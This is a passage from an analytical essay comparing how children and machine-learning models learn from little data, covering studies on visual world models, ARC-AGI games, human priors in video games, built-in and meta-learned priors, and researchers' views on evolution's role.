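The motion result is impressive because the Zero-shot World Model, unlike the specialized models, learned without examples that gave the correct answers. However, the specialist in that column saw only the same two frames. A specialist that could follow a point through the entire video reached 75%.

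The physics test is less demanding than a score of 95% suggests. It has 100 scenes of a hand moving one or two objects on a table, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. V-JEPA 2 scored 96% on it with its usual training data. On a finer scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction, the Zero-shot World Model scored 0.93 at moving an object as a whole and 0.74 to 0.79 when one object was resting on another.

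### One child's video

Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. On most tasks, it did about as well as the version trained on 868 hours. This was still true when the network went through the video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day.

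At ten waking hours a day, 132 hours of video is about 13 days of experience. That is very little, even if footage spread over 21 months is more varied than 13 consecutive days would be. But a nine-month-old already reaches for things, turns to look at them, and expects objects to be solid. The camera points wherever the child's head points, so the child's expectations may have selected footage that is good to learn from. Video from the first weeks of life would better test whether a learner can start from nothing.

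### The effect of what the network can't see

The most informative experiment changed only which patches were hidden during training. Aw and colleagues used the same children's video and the same network, in the smaller version with 170 million parameters:

| Visible during training | Motion accuracy | Depth accuracy | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | 62% | 94% | 0.50 |
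| 55% of each frame | 48% | 74% | 0.21 |
| 10% of each frame | 54% | 72% | 0.48 |

In the first two rows, the network sees the same total amount, 110% of a frame, but the scores differ because that amount is divided differently. When the network sees half of each frame, it can often fill a gap from the surrounding patches, so it has less need to work out what moved. Hiding patches therefore gives the network an inductive bias towards motion without building in any knowledge of objects. This supports the idea that a suitable bias saves data, and the bias can be much simpler than a belief about objects.

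### What the model has not been tested on

Object permanence is the biggest omission. The network compares two frames less than half a second apart, so it can't remember what went behind a screen. Aw and colleagues left such tests out because a failure might only mean that the network lacked memory. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the model has not been tested on the question behind the drawbridge experiment.

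The results on weight are only preliminary. In 12 scenes, the model predicted that a heavy object would push a light one away and that a light one would come to rest against a heavy one. The model does not learn kinds of things, such as cups or dogs. When several outcomes are possible, it predicts a blurry average of them.

During training, the network got good at depth first, then physics, then motion and finally objects. Aw and colleagues treat this order as a prediction to test on children, and warn that it partly reflects how hard each benchmark is. There is little evidence yet on whether children learn in the same way.

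### Architectural nativism

Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism". On this view, evolution supplies the architecture, the learning algorithm and a few short programs for reading answers out of the network, and the learner gets everything else from experience. They suggest the programs could be fixed circuits, simple enough for a small genome to specify, though children might also learn them. They think their results challenge strong nativists, who believe that infants are born with concepts of objects.

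A nativist could reply that the programs contain some of those concepts. The program for finding objects treats whatever moves together as one thing, which is very close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, and the benchmark for that task is called SpelkeBench. Aw and colleagues could answer that the network learned from video which parts of a scene move together, and that the program only uses this knowledge.

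Replacing the programs with a simpler method that matches patches by similarity gives a rough estimate of how much the programs contribute. Accuracy fell from 62% to 53% for motion and from 94% to 87% for depth, and the overlap for objects fell from 0.50 to 0.42. Most of the ability evidently came from what the network had learned. But the simpler method is also built in, so the experiment doesn't show what the network could do without such help.

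In the terms used for the chicks, the model has innate architecture, an innate learning rule and perhaps a little innate content. It shows that this combination can be enough for several early visual abilities, though infants may develop them some other way.

### Whether watching is enough

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, to test whether a model learns physics better from a child's view of the world than from internet video. Their model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on about 3,700 times as much video, scored 52%, and another V-JEPA model, trained on 128 hours of online tutorials, scored 54%.

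Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest that children learn physics partly by relating what they see to how they move, and that models need data about actions and motion too.

That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. When every model scores near chance, the test can't show whether one kind of data is better than another. The models may have failed for lack of memory, which adding data about movement wouldn't fix. Su and colleagues acknowledge that 472 hours is much less than a child sees.

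The Stanford results point to the learning method instead, at least for events that take less than half a second. V-JEPA 2 and the Zero-shot World Model trained on the same 868 hours of children's video and scored 37% and 95%, respectively, on the physics test. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because V-JEPA 2 predicts internal descriptions and the Zero-shot World Model predicts pixels. Still, the video must have contained enough information for a learner with the right bias to do well on the test. Nobody has yet shown this for events in which an object stays out of sight.

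### More accurate than people

A model could pass all these tests and still represent objects differently from people. When people predict how things will move, they seem to use rough shapes that smooth over the details, much as video games do to calculate collisions. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 178 people watched one shape move towards another, which then disappeared. They pressed a key when they thought the two had touched, and responded about 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading for a dent than when it was heading for a bulge, as if they had mentally filled in the dent.

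Gizdov and colleagues trained 16 image models to outline similar shapes and calculated when the outlines would meet. Early in training, the outlines were too rough to match people's judgements, and by the end they were too exact. The match was best partway through training, and larger models tended to reach that point sooner.

The match is only in the average size of one small effect, and simple geometric smoothing of the true outlines fits people's judgements equally well. Still, the result is a reason for caution about step 4 of the argument, because machines can differ from people when they no longer make a human error, as well as when they lack a human prior.

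### Puzzles that assume core knowledge

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, assumes core knowledge and measures what a learner can do with it. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The ARC tests assume core knowledge to make comparisons between learners fair. A chess player will pick up a new variant of chess faster than a beginner, but that doesn't make them a more efficient learner. The designers therefore try to use only ideas that everyone has from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and to avoid language and culture. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person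 can.

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), people can solve all of the games, though any one person may not be able to solve them all. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting a model to the games and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the adapted software, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

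The two setups differ mainly in memory. The standard software carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted software preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that with the same two features, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which leading models had not got past the first.

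Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the connecting software for the score. That seems too harsh, because neither of the software's features tells the model anything about a particular game, and human players remember their own reasoning unaided. The higher score is therefore the better comparison with people.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. It worked out the games' mechanics as compact logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize revised five of its published metrics after launch, so this percentage is somewhat uncertain. Even so, a machine can now learn a new game from about as little experience as a person, counting only experience of that game.

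GPT-6 Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played the games, so its success doesn't show how much data a machine needs to acquire core knowledge. It does show that a learner can succeed at them without the version of that knowledge that evolution gave humans.

Programmers can also write core knowledge in by hand. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain the example grids, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

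That is inexpensive, but systems built on language models score far higher. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. In the games, the agent tests guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder attributes the scores to a combination of many design choices. Hand-written priors evidently help a solver that has little else, but a system with enough earlier training can do without them.

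Models can also do well with more modest priors. Many solvers receive the grids as text, which hides that a square touches the one below it. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues drew the grids as pictures and trained an ordinary vision transformer on ARC puzzles alone, with some extra training on the examples in each test puzzle. It solved about 54.5% of ARC-AGI-1. Combined with a U-Net, a convolutional network, it solved 60.4%, close to the average human score. The transformer had assumptions about layout, such as that a pattern stays the same when it moves or changes size, but no built-in concept of an object.

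## Experiments that remove or add priors

Infants know something about objects, but this doesn't prove that such knowledge is why people learn from little data. People also have bigger brains than today's networks and choose what to explore, and either might help explain it. To measure how much data a prior saves, an experimenter has to change the prior, or make it useless, and keep the task the same.

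### Hiding the cues

Nobody can delete an adult's knowledge of ladders, but a game designer can stop it from helping. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players only to finish as fast as possible. They then altered the game to hide or disturb different cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same, and had 120 new people play each version:

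| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 |
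| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

In the last version, players took eleven times as long as in the original and died 40 times on average instead of 3.3. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because so many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve the game only by memorizing it.

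The cues help partly by revealing the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most general priors matter most, namely that distinct things are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. They add that infants acquire the priors in roughly the order of their importance in the game. The times don't clearly support this ranking. The version with decoys also used plain blocks, which added 2.5 minutes on their own, so the decoys added only another 3.4. The order reverses if the effects are measured as ratios, because plain blocks made the game take 2.4 times as long, and adding decoys made it take 1.8 times as long again.

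To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent, a program that gets extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. It started with no knowledge of keys or ladders, so hiding them should not have slowed it down. The researchers used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent, and they averaged only over successful runs. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what could be climbed made no significant difference. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the experience the agent needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias toward treating similar things alike and so relied on the cue they had removed.

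Hiding the cues did not make people as slow as the agent, though. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 inputs, or just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million. At that rate, 20 minutes of play is around 60,000 inputs, which is less than a sixtieth of the agent's total even though the game was bigger. Players could also still rely on gravity, the arrow keys and the game having a goal. The hidden cues therefore explain an important part of the gap in sample efficiency, but not all of it. Some of those cues also depended on learned rather than innate knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors.

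### A program that knows what games are made of

The reverse experiment gives a machine some of the knowledge that people bring to a game. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces EMPA, a program built on the assumption that a game contains objects, simple physics, agents with goals, and rules for what happens when two things touch. EMPA compares many possible descriptions of the game, uses Bayes' rule to find the ones that best explain its observations, and plans by simulating the most probable one. If it has not yet observed two kinds of object touching, it plans a way to test what happens when they do.

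The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, drawing every object as a coloured square so that its appearance gave nothing away. They scored learning efficiency as

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, for a score above 0.005. DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third. Even if we count only those 250,000 steps, DDQN's score is 0.0000032, less than 1/1,500 of EMPA's.

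EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in about two-thirds. DDQN was over 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, a more advanced version of DDQN, was no better on average.

EMPA's prior fitted these games extremely well. Its hypotheses are written in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the same language that defines the games. A game with ten kinds of object still has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers (the base-2 logarithm of that number) could identify the right one. EMPA also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, so one collision can settle a rule. It is given a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in an image.

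The comparison with DDQN also exaggerates how much experience the prior saves. Tsividis and colleagues point out that such networks are still moving at random during the first thousand steps, and people have usually finished by then. They do not present these networks as serious models of human learning. Newer programs such as EfficientZero V2 learn far faster than DDQN without any built-in knowledge of objects.

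Removing parts of EMPA is more informative, because the rest of the program stays the same. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN did. Its built-in assumption that games have rules about contact was of little use when it didn't seek out contacts. People had an advantage over EMPA because they expected a game to have a single way to win and stopped looking once they had found it, while EMPA sometimes kept searching for others.

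### Weaker assumptions about objects

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, gave their program less specific knowledge and had it start from the game's pixels. AXIOM assumes that the pixels belong to a limited number of objects, each with a position, colour and size. It also assumes that objects move in a few simple ways, such as falling or sliding, and switch between them depending on things like the nearest object and the player's action. It has to learn which objects, movements and interactions a game contains. It adds a new category when its existing ones don't explain an observation well, and every 500 frames it tries to merge categories that it can treat alike.

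The researchers tested it on ten games with a limit of 10,000 steps, which is three to six minutes of play at 30 to 60 steps a second. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two of the most sample-efficient neural-network agents at the time. These are the total rewards in six of the games, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM | AXIOM with a preset contact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
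| Hunt | 4 | 6 | 206 | 231 |
| Gold | −26 | −21 | 190 | 189 |
| Impact | 122 | 168 | 189 | 192 |
| Jump | −96 | −55 | −55 | −38 |
| Drive | −37 | −45 | −49 | −22 |
| Cross | −48 | −27 | −68 | −18 |

By average reward, AXIOM beat both other programs in six games, tied with the better one in two, and trailed both in Drive and Cross, though Heins and colleagues describe it as better than or on a par with them in every game. For the last column, the researchers set the distance at which objects affect each other, which AXIOM otherwise has to learn. Given this knowledge, it had the highest average of the three programs in all ten games. But the researchers had to tune the distance separately for each game, which made AXIOM less general.

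The games also suited AXIOM's assumptions, because the same researchers designed them around single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and occasionally interact. They intended people to be able to learn the games within minutes, but report no human scores for comparison. They say the main limitation is having to engineer the priors by hand, and hope to have programs discover such priors from data before moving on to games like Atari's.

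### Priors learned from artificial languages

Training can also supply a prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths first trained a network on artificial languages, mostly ones with short definitions, to give it a preference for simple rules. They tested it on 56 languages it had not seen, such as the one made up of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A Bayesian program with a similar preference written in by hand needed about a tenth as many examples as an ordinary network. The network trained to prefer simple rules came close to the Bayesian program, with the same architecture as the ordinary network. It also took at most 2.5 minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian program took between a minute and a week.

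The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the practised network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The gap was largest for small networks trained on only a thirty-second of the text, at 51.2 against 57.4. The practised network was also better at long chains of phrases, such as "the cup on the tray on the shelf in the hall", which resemble the repeated patterns in its practice languages.

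The network may not have acquired the prior that McCoy and Griffiths intended. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that practice on a single language could help as much as practice on 5,000. If the network had learned a prior from that one language, it should have favoured that language and done badly on the rest. They also varied how often the network practised on simple and complex languages, and found that a preference for simplicity was not necessary. They argue that practice builds reusable mechanisms, such as a counter. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of network that can't learn to count in this way.

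*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well et al., 2026) argues that distilling Bayesian priors into a network only gives it a good starting point. The original experiments stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples of a new language. When Well and colleagues trained the network for about 55 passes, it fitted its examples more and more closely but got worse at predicting new strings. A Bayesian learner would normally resist this overfitting.

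They also tested whether the network could learn that a string consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, it scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number. Training the network on a hundred times as many examples raised its limit only to 45.

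Still, after just ten examples, none with more than four As, the network got strings of up to 51 As right. To do this, it almost certainly needed something like a counter from its earlier training. The network clearly had an inductive bias, but it differed from the preference for simple rules that its designers had written down.

### Cellular automata before text

A cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell changes at each step according to a rule based on its neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of such grids, using a different random rule for each sequence. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of grids and then on ordinary text, carrying over all the weights except those that handle individual tokens.

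Models trained first on grids reached the final performance of ordinary models 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, and ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text, a 1.6-fold speedup means that 0.16 billion tokens of grids replaced about 37 billion tokens of text. Training first on grids even worked better than training first on ten times as much English.

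Poorly chosen starting weights may explain much of that saving, which would be surprisingly large for data that contain no words, objects or people. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and at first found a similar benefit, 5.4%. They then made the random starting weights for tokens much smaller. This change alone improved the model without grids by 9.0%, and adding grids no longer helped.

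They also found that earlier experiments may have put the English warm-up at a disadvantage. Those experiments reset part of the training process between the warm-up and the main text, which made the final result worse when both stages were English.

Lee and colleagues have some evidence that training on the grids does more than give models good starting values. Their models beat a control whose starting weights had improved statistics. Compared with models with random weights, the trained models also had 22 times as many components that detect an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. These components are useful for text too.

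Stern and colleagues found that a warm-up on grids or nested brackets still helped when text was scarce, even with the best starting weights for each method. The benefit appeared with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a person might learn from. It was gone by a billion tokens, which is consistent with a prior, whose influence should shrink as data accumulate.

But the warm-up reduced the amount of text needed by using extra computing power. When every model used the same amount of computing power, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens gave better predictions than using some of that power to train on artificial data. The models also lost the ability to predict grids once training moved on to text. Mixing grids into the text throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve text prediction.

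### Teaching a concept first

Infants learn some concepts before others, and the early ones may make the later ones easier to learn. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tested this with a task based on the psychologist Woodward's experiments, in which infants attributed goals to people but not to inanimate objects. A cartoon figure moves to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and a network predicts whether the figure will go left or right next. Living figures go to the object they chose before, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, repeat their earlier path.

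One network received a label marking the figure as animate or inanimate. With 320 training examples, it soon predicted perfectly, while a network without the label reached about 80% accuracy. With four times as many examples, the second network reached only 87%. The label made the task much easier because the correct answer depends on whether the figure is animate.

A later experiment made the comparison fairer by showing both networks at the start whether the figure moved by itself, a cue that infants use. One network first learned to recognize animate figures from 320 examples, then learned the prediction task from 640 more and reached nearly 100%. The other had to learn everything at once and reached about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest set.

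This shows that splitting up a task can save a lot of data, but the first network still had correct labels for the intermediate concept, which an infant doesn't get, and teachers who knew which concept would be useful. To isolate the effect of order, one would have to train the other network on the same labels and the prediction task at the same time.

General training can teach a model the concept without any such lesson. Treger and Ullman gave a similar test to 200 adults and several models that are now at least a generation old. Adults gave the expected answer for 75% of animate figures and 81% of inanimate ones. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 85% and 88%, so it evidently distinguished between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% and 94% because it mostly predicted that people and animals would repeat their earlier path, as it did for balls.

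### When a prior does not fit

The savings were largest where the prior most closely described the task. EMPA could express the rules of almost every game it played, and the label that Treger and Ullman provided was half the solution. Grids and artificial languages have much less in common with English, and they helped mainly when there was little English to learn from. The studies use different measures and baselines, so one can't rank them precisely, but variations within each study show the same pattern.

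Which grids helped most depended on what the model was trained on next. Lee and colleagues roughly estimated each sequence's complexity by measuring how far a standard program could compress it. Complex grids were the best preparation for web text, while simpler ones were better for computer code, which is more repetitive. The size of these differences is uncertain because the comparisons used the original starting weights.

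Merging similar experiences raised AXIOM's reward in Hunt from 48 to 206, because it could apply what it learned in one place to another. In Cross, merging lowered its average reward from −34 to −68, because it merged categories too early and stopped exploring.

In another test, Heins and colleagues changed the shape or colour of every object halfway through a game. AXIOM coped with new shapes, but it treated recoloured objects as new kinds of object and had to relearn how they behaved. Its performance recovered when the researchers had it identify objects by shape alone.

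People have similar trouble when their expectations are wrong. They took 6.1 minutes in the game with misleading pictures, compared with 4.3 when plain blocks replaced the pictures. Dubey and colleagues also made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

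## Learning that evolution could not have prepared

Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for obstacles and moving objects, but almost no time to prepare people for algebra. For this reason, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks innate priors may explain why people see and move so well, but probably not why they learn so well in general. He made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

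Sutskever's argument depends on how old a skill is. Human ancestors always had to move around, so if people learn a new movement faster than any robot, evolution may have given them a very good prior for it. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn these quickly and robustly, Sutskever concludes, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He says much the same about language, though less firmly.

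Evolution may have prepared people for part of learning to drive. Cars are new, but Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognize them well enough for driving, even though he had spent most of his childhood at home. He says evolved vision could explain this. He attributes the rest of a teenager's progress to a reliable sense of how well they are driving, which lets them correct mistakes without a teacher.

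A pupil who has five hours of mathematics lessons a week for 40 weeks a year gets 2,400 hours in twelve years. At 20 exercises an hour, that is 48,000 exercises, which is very few by the standards of machine learning. Sutskever's comparison is between people and models, so this is the relevant standard. People may still not learn mathematics quickly in absolute terms, since many leave school struggling with algebra after all those lessons.

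### What a genome can hold

The size of the genome seems to support Sutskever. Each of its 3 billion base pairs is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a figure of 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per base pair. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, and some of those bits are needed for the rest of the body. The genome therefore can't list the strength of every synapse.

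But a strong prior can be very short. Suppose one layer of a network turns a picture of 100 by 100 pixels into a map of the same size. If every pixel can influence every point on the map, the layer has 100 million adjustable weights. A convolutional layer that applies one 3-by-3 filter everywhere has nine, and a programmer can specify it in one line of code. At 8 bits per weight, with an error rate and a risk of 5% each, the formula for how many examples are always enough gives about 11 billion for the first layer and 1,060 for the second.

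Those numbers are guarantees, and real networks need far fewer examples. They also depend on one filter being enough for the task. Still, they show why the genome argument counts against a stored model but not against priors in general. An expectation that objects persist might also take few bits to state, but it is harder to build in, because the genome would have to connect it to whichever neurons come to represent objects, and those may depend on what the child sees.

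### Old knowledge in new subjects

A new subject can draw on old abilities. Number and space are both proposed core knowledge systems, and a student who plots an equation as a curve is using space to understand number. A programmer looking for a bug reasons about causes. Video games are also recent, yet people took eleven times as long to finish one when Dubey and colleagues hid the cues about its objects. Innate priors could therefore help people learn algebra even if none of those priors is specific to it.

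Much of what people bring to a new skill is itself learned. A student who starts programming at 18 can already read, follow a recipe and plan a journey. Sutskever doesn't think this resolves the puzzle of human sample efficiency. He told Patel that a 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. If childhood supplies such useful priors, we still need to explain how children acquire them from so little data.

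Sutskever's choice between a complicated prior and better learning is also less clear-cut, because no learner can generalize without a bias. A method that learns algebra from few examples must favour the kinds of rule that occur in algebra, and if evolution produced the method, that bias is innate. His argument is good evidence against explaining everything by innate content, such as specific expectations about objects, but it does not rule out an innate architecture, learning rule or reward.

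### What each new skill costs

*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that a pretrained model still needs more data and practice than an educated adult to learn a new skill. If evolution and childhood explained the whole gap, the two should need about the same amount. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. The essay estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

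This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks better starting knowledge would be enough. But the bills reflect how much data developers buy, which may be far more than the models need. Kim and colleagues found this to be true of the mathematics training they tested. The repeated attempts also use mostly computing time, since the experts supply each task only once. And a company that sells a model to millions of customers wants it to handle nearly every kind of document, which is more than anyone asks of a new employee.

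A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for machines to do complex, open-ended tasks. By Sutskever's own test, this gap is weak evidence about general learning ability, because steering an arm towards a cup relies on vision and hand movements, where he thinks evolution helped most.

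### Learning a subject from the prompt

Models can also learn without new training, as when they pick up an invented notation from one example in the prompt. Steven Byrnes, the neuroscience blogger, doubts that this extends to a whole subject. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he proposes training a model on text from which everything related to linear algebra has been removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail.

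His reason is that such a model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and its weights never change along the way. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and each of those steps uses up layers. The model would have to process the textbooks from scratch at every token, whereas a student who read them for weeks would change the connections in her brain, so that sentences that were gibberish at first became easy.

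Other participants reply that once the model has worked out what a matrix does, it can write a clear explanation in its notes, which its early layers can use when it processes the next token. Training could reward it for writing explanations that help it. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more text like a textbook's, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, its own notes couldn't either.

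That answer seems too strong. An explanation written for one question can leave out most of the subject, and it can give the result of several reasoning steps without the steps themselves. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games depended heavily on software that preserved its earlier reasoning. This is at least a small example of a model building on what it has just learned, though the rules of those games are far simpler than linear algebra. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, and a participant who thinks notes might be enough still expects current models to fail it.

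One participant mentions a possible way around the fixed weights, a method from Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, which he takes to mean forming new concepts and then building on them indefinitely.

### Rewards or a better algorithm

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks evolution's main contribution was to determine what the brain learns from (interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, December 2025). Machine learning researchers like simple loss functions, such as how badly a model predicts the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain uses many loss functions, which vary by region and stage of development and together make up a curriculum.

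This would fit easily into a genome. Patel suggests that a reward function could be a single line of code and that evolution might have needed a thousand such functions. At 50 characters a line, they would take up 50 kilobytes, or 1/15,000 of the genome's 750 megabytes.

The harder problem is connecting a fixed reward to things that evolution never encountered. Marblestone adopts an answer from Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and has simple senses of its own. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a world model. Here is how the two might work together:

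1. Something small and dark rushes towards a child, and the steering subsystem makes the child flinch.
2. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the world model just before it.
3. The child's concept of a spider is a good predictor, so it comes to set off the alarm by itself.
4. The words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same concept, and the child is alarmed without having seen anything.

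Evolution has to specify only the flinch and the predictor, because the world model does the generalizing. The same mechanism might connect social instincts to the people and ideas a person later cares about.

Marblestone cites maps of cell types in the mouse brain, which show many more kinds of cell in the steering regions than in the cortex. He argues that innate wiring needs distinct cell types so that one cell can recognize another, whereas a learning system can repeat the same few. The difference is a plausible sign that most of the innate detail is in the steering regions. It doesn't show that the detail consists of rewards, or how much data it saves. Marblestone also says that nobody yet knows what most of these circuits do.

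Two experiments described earlier had mixed results. Aw and colleagues made their network much better at picking out objects by changing which parts of a video it had to predict, without adding any knowledge. But Dubey and colleagues' curiosity-driven agent still needed over a thousand times as many inputs as people did, even with an extra reward for exploring. That reward was very crude, so a better set of rewards might have helped more.

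Sutskever also suspects that evolution shaped the way people judge their own progress. In the usual training, a reasoning model may take thousands of steps before a grader marks its answer, and that one mark adjusts every step. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, which suggests to him that emotions are part of the human value function. This is only one case, and the damage may have affected more than the man's emotions. Sutskever told Patel that anything you can do with a value function, you can do without one, only more slowly. The added speed would help explain why people need less practice, but he considers models' poor generalization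 a more fundamental problem.

Byrnes puts more weight on the learning algorithm. He believes that the cortex is roughly one learning algorithm repeated many times, starts out more or less random, and is the main source of human intelligence. He thinks it belongs to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, which plans with a learned world model. His best evidence is that people with essentially the same brain design as their ancestors invented farming, science and computers. This is close to Sutskever's argument from mathematics, and it is hard to see how rewards for eating or making friends could explain these inventions on their own.

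This view is weak because it attributes human efficiency to something nobody can yet describe or test. Known forms of model-based learning do save data, as EfficientZero V2 did on most Atari games, but its failure at Private Eye could mean either that it has the wrong algorithm or that it lacks knowledge of doors and keys. If a learning algorithm started from random weights and mastered both Private Eye and a programming language with no more experience than a human needs, that would show Byrnes and Sutskever are right.

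### Mathematics as a test

Sutskever says models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and he connects this to their need for so much data with a story about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. In November 2025 he suggested that this might be why models did so well on tests but kept alternating between the same two bugs in real code.

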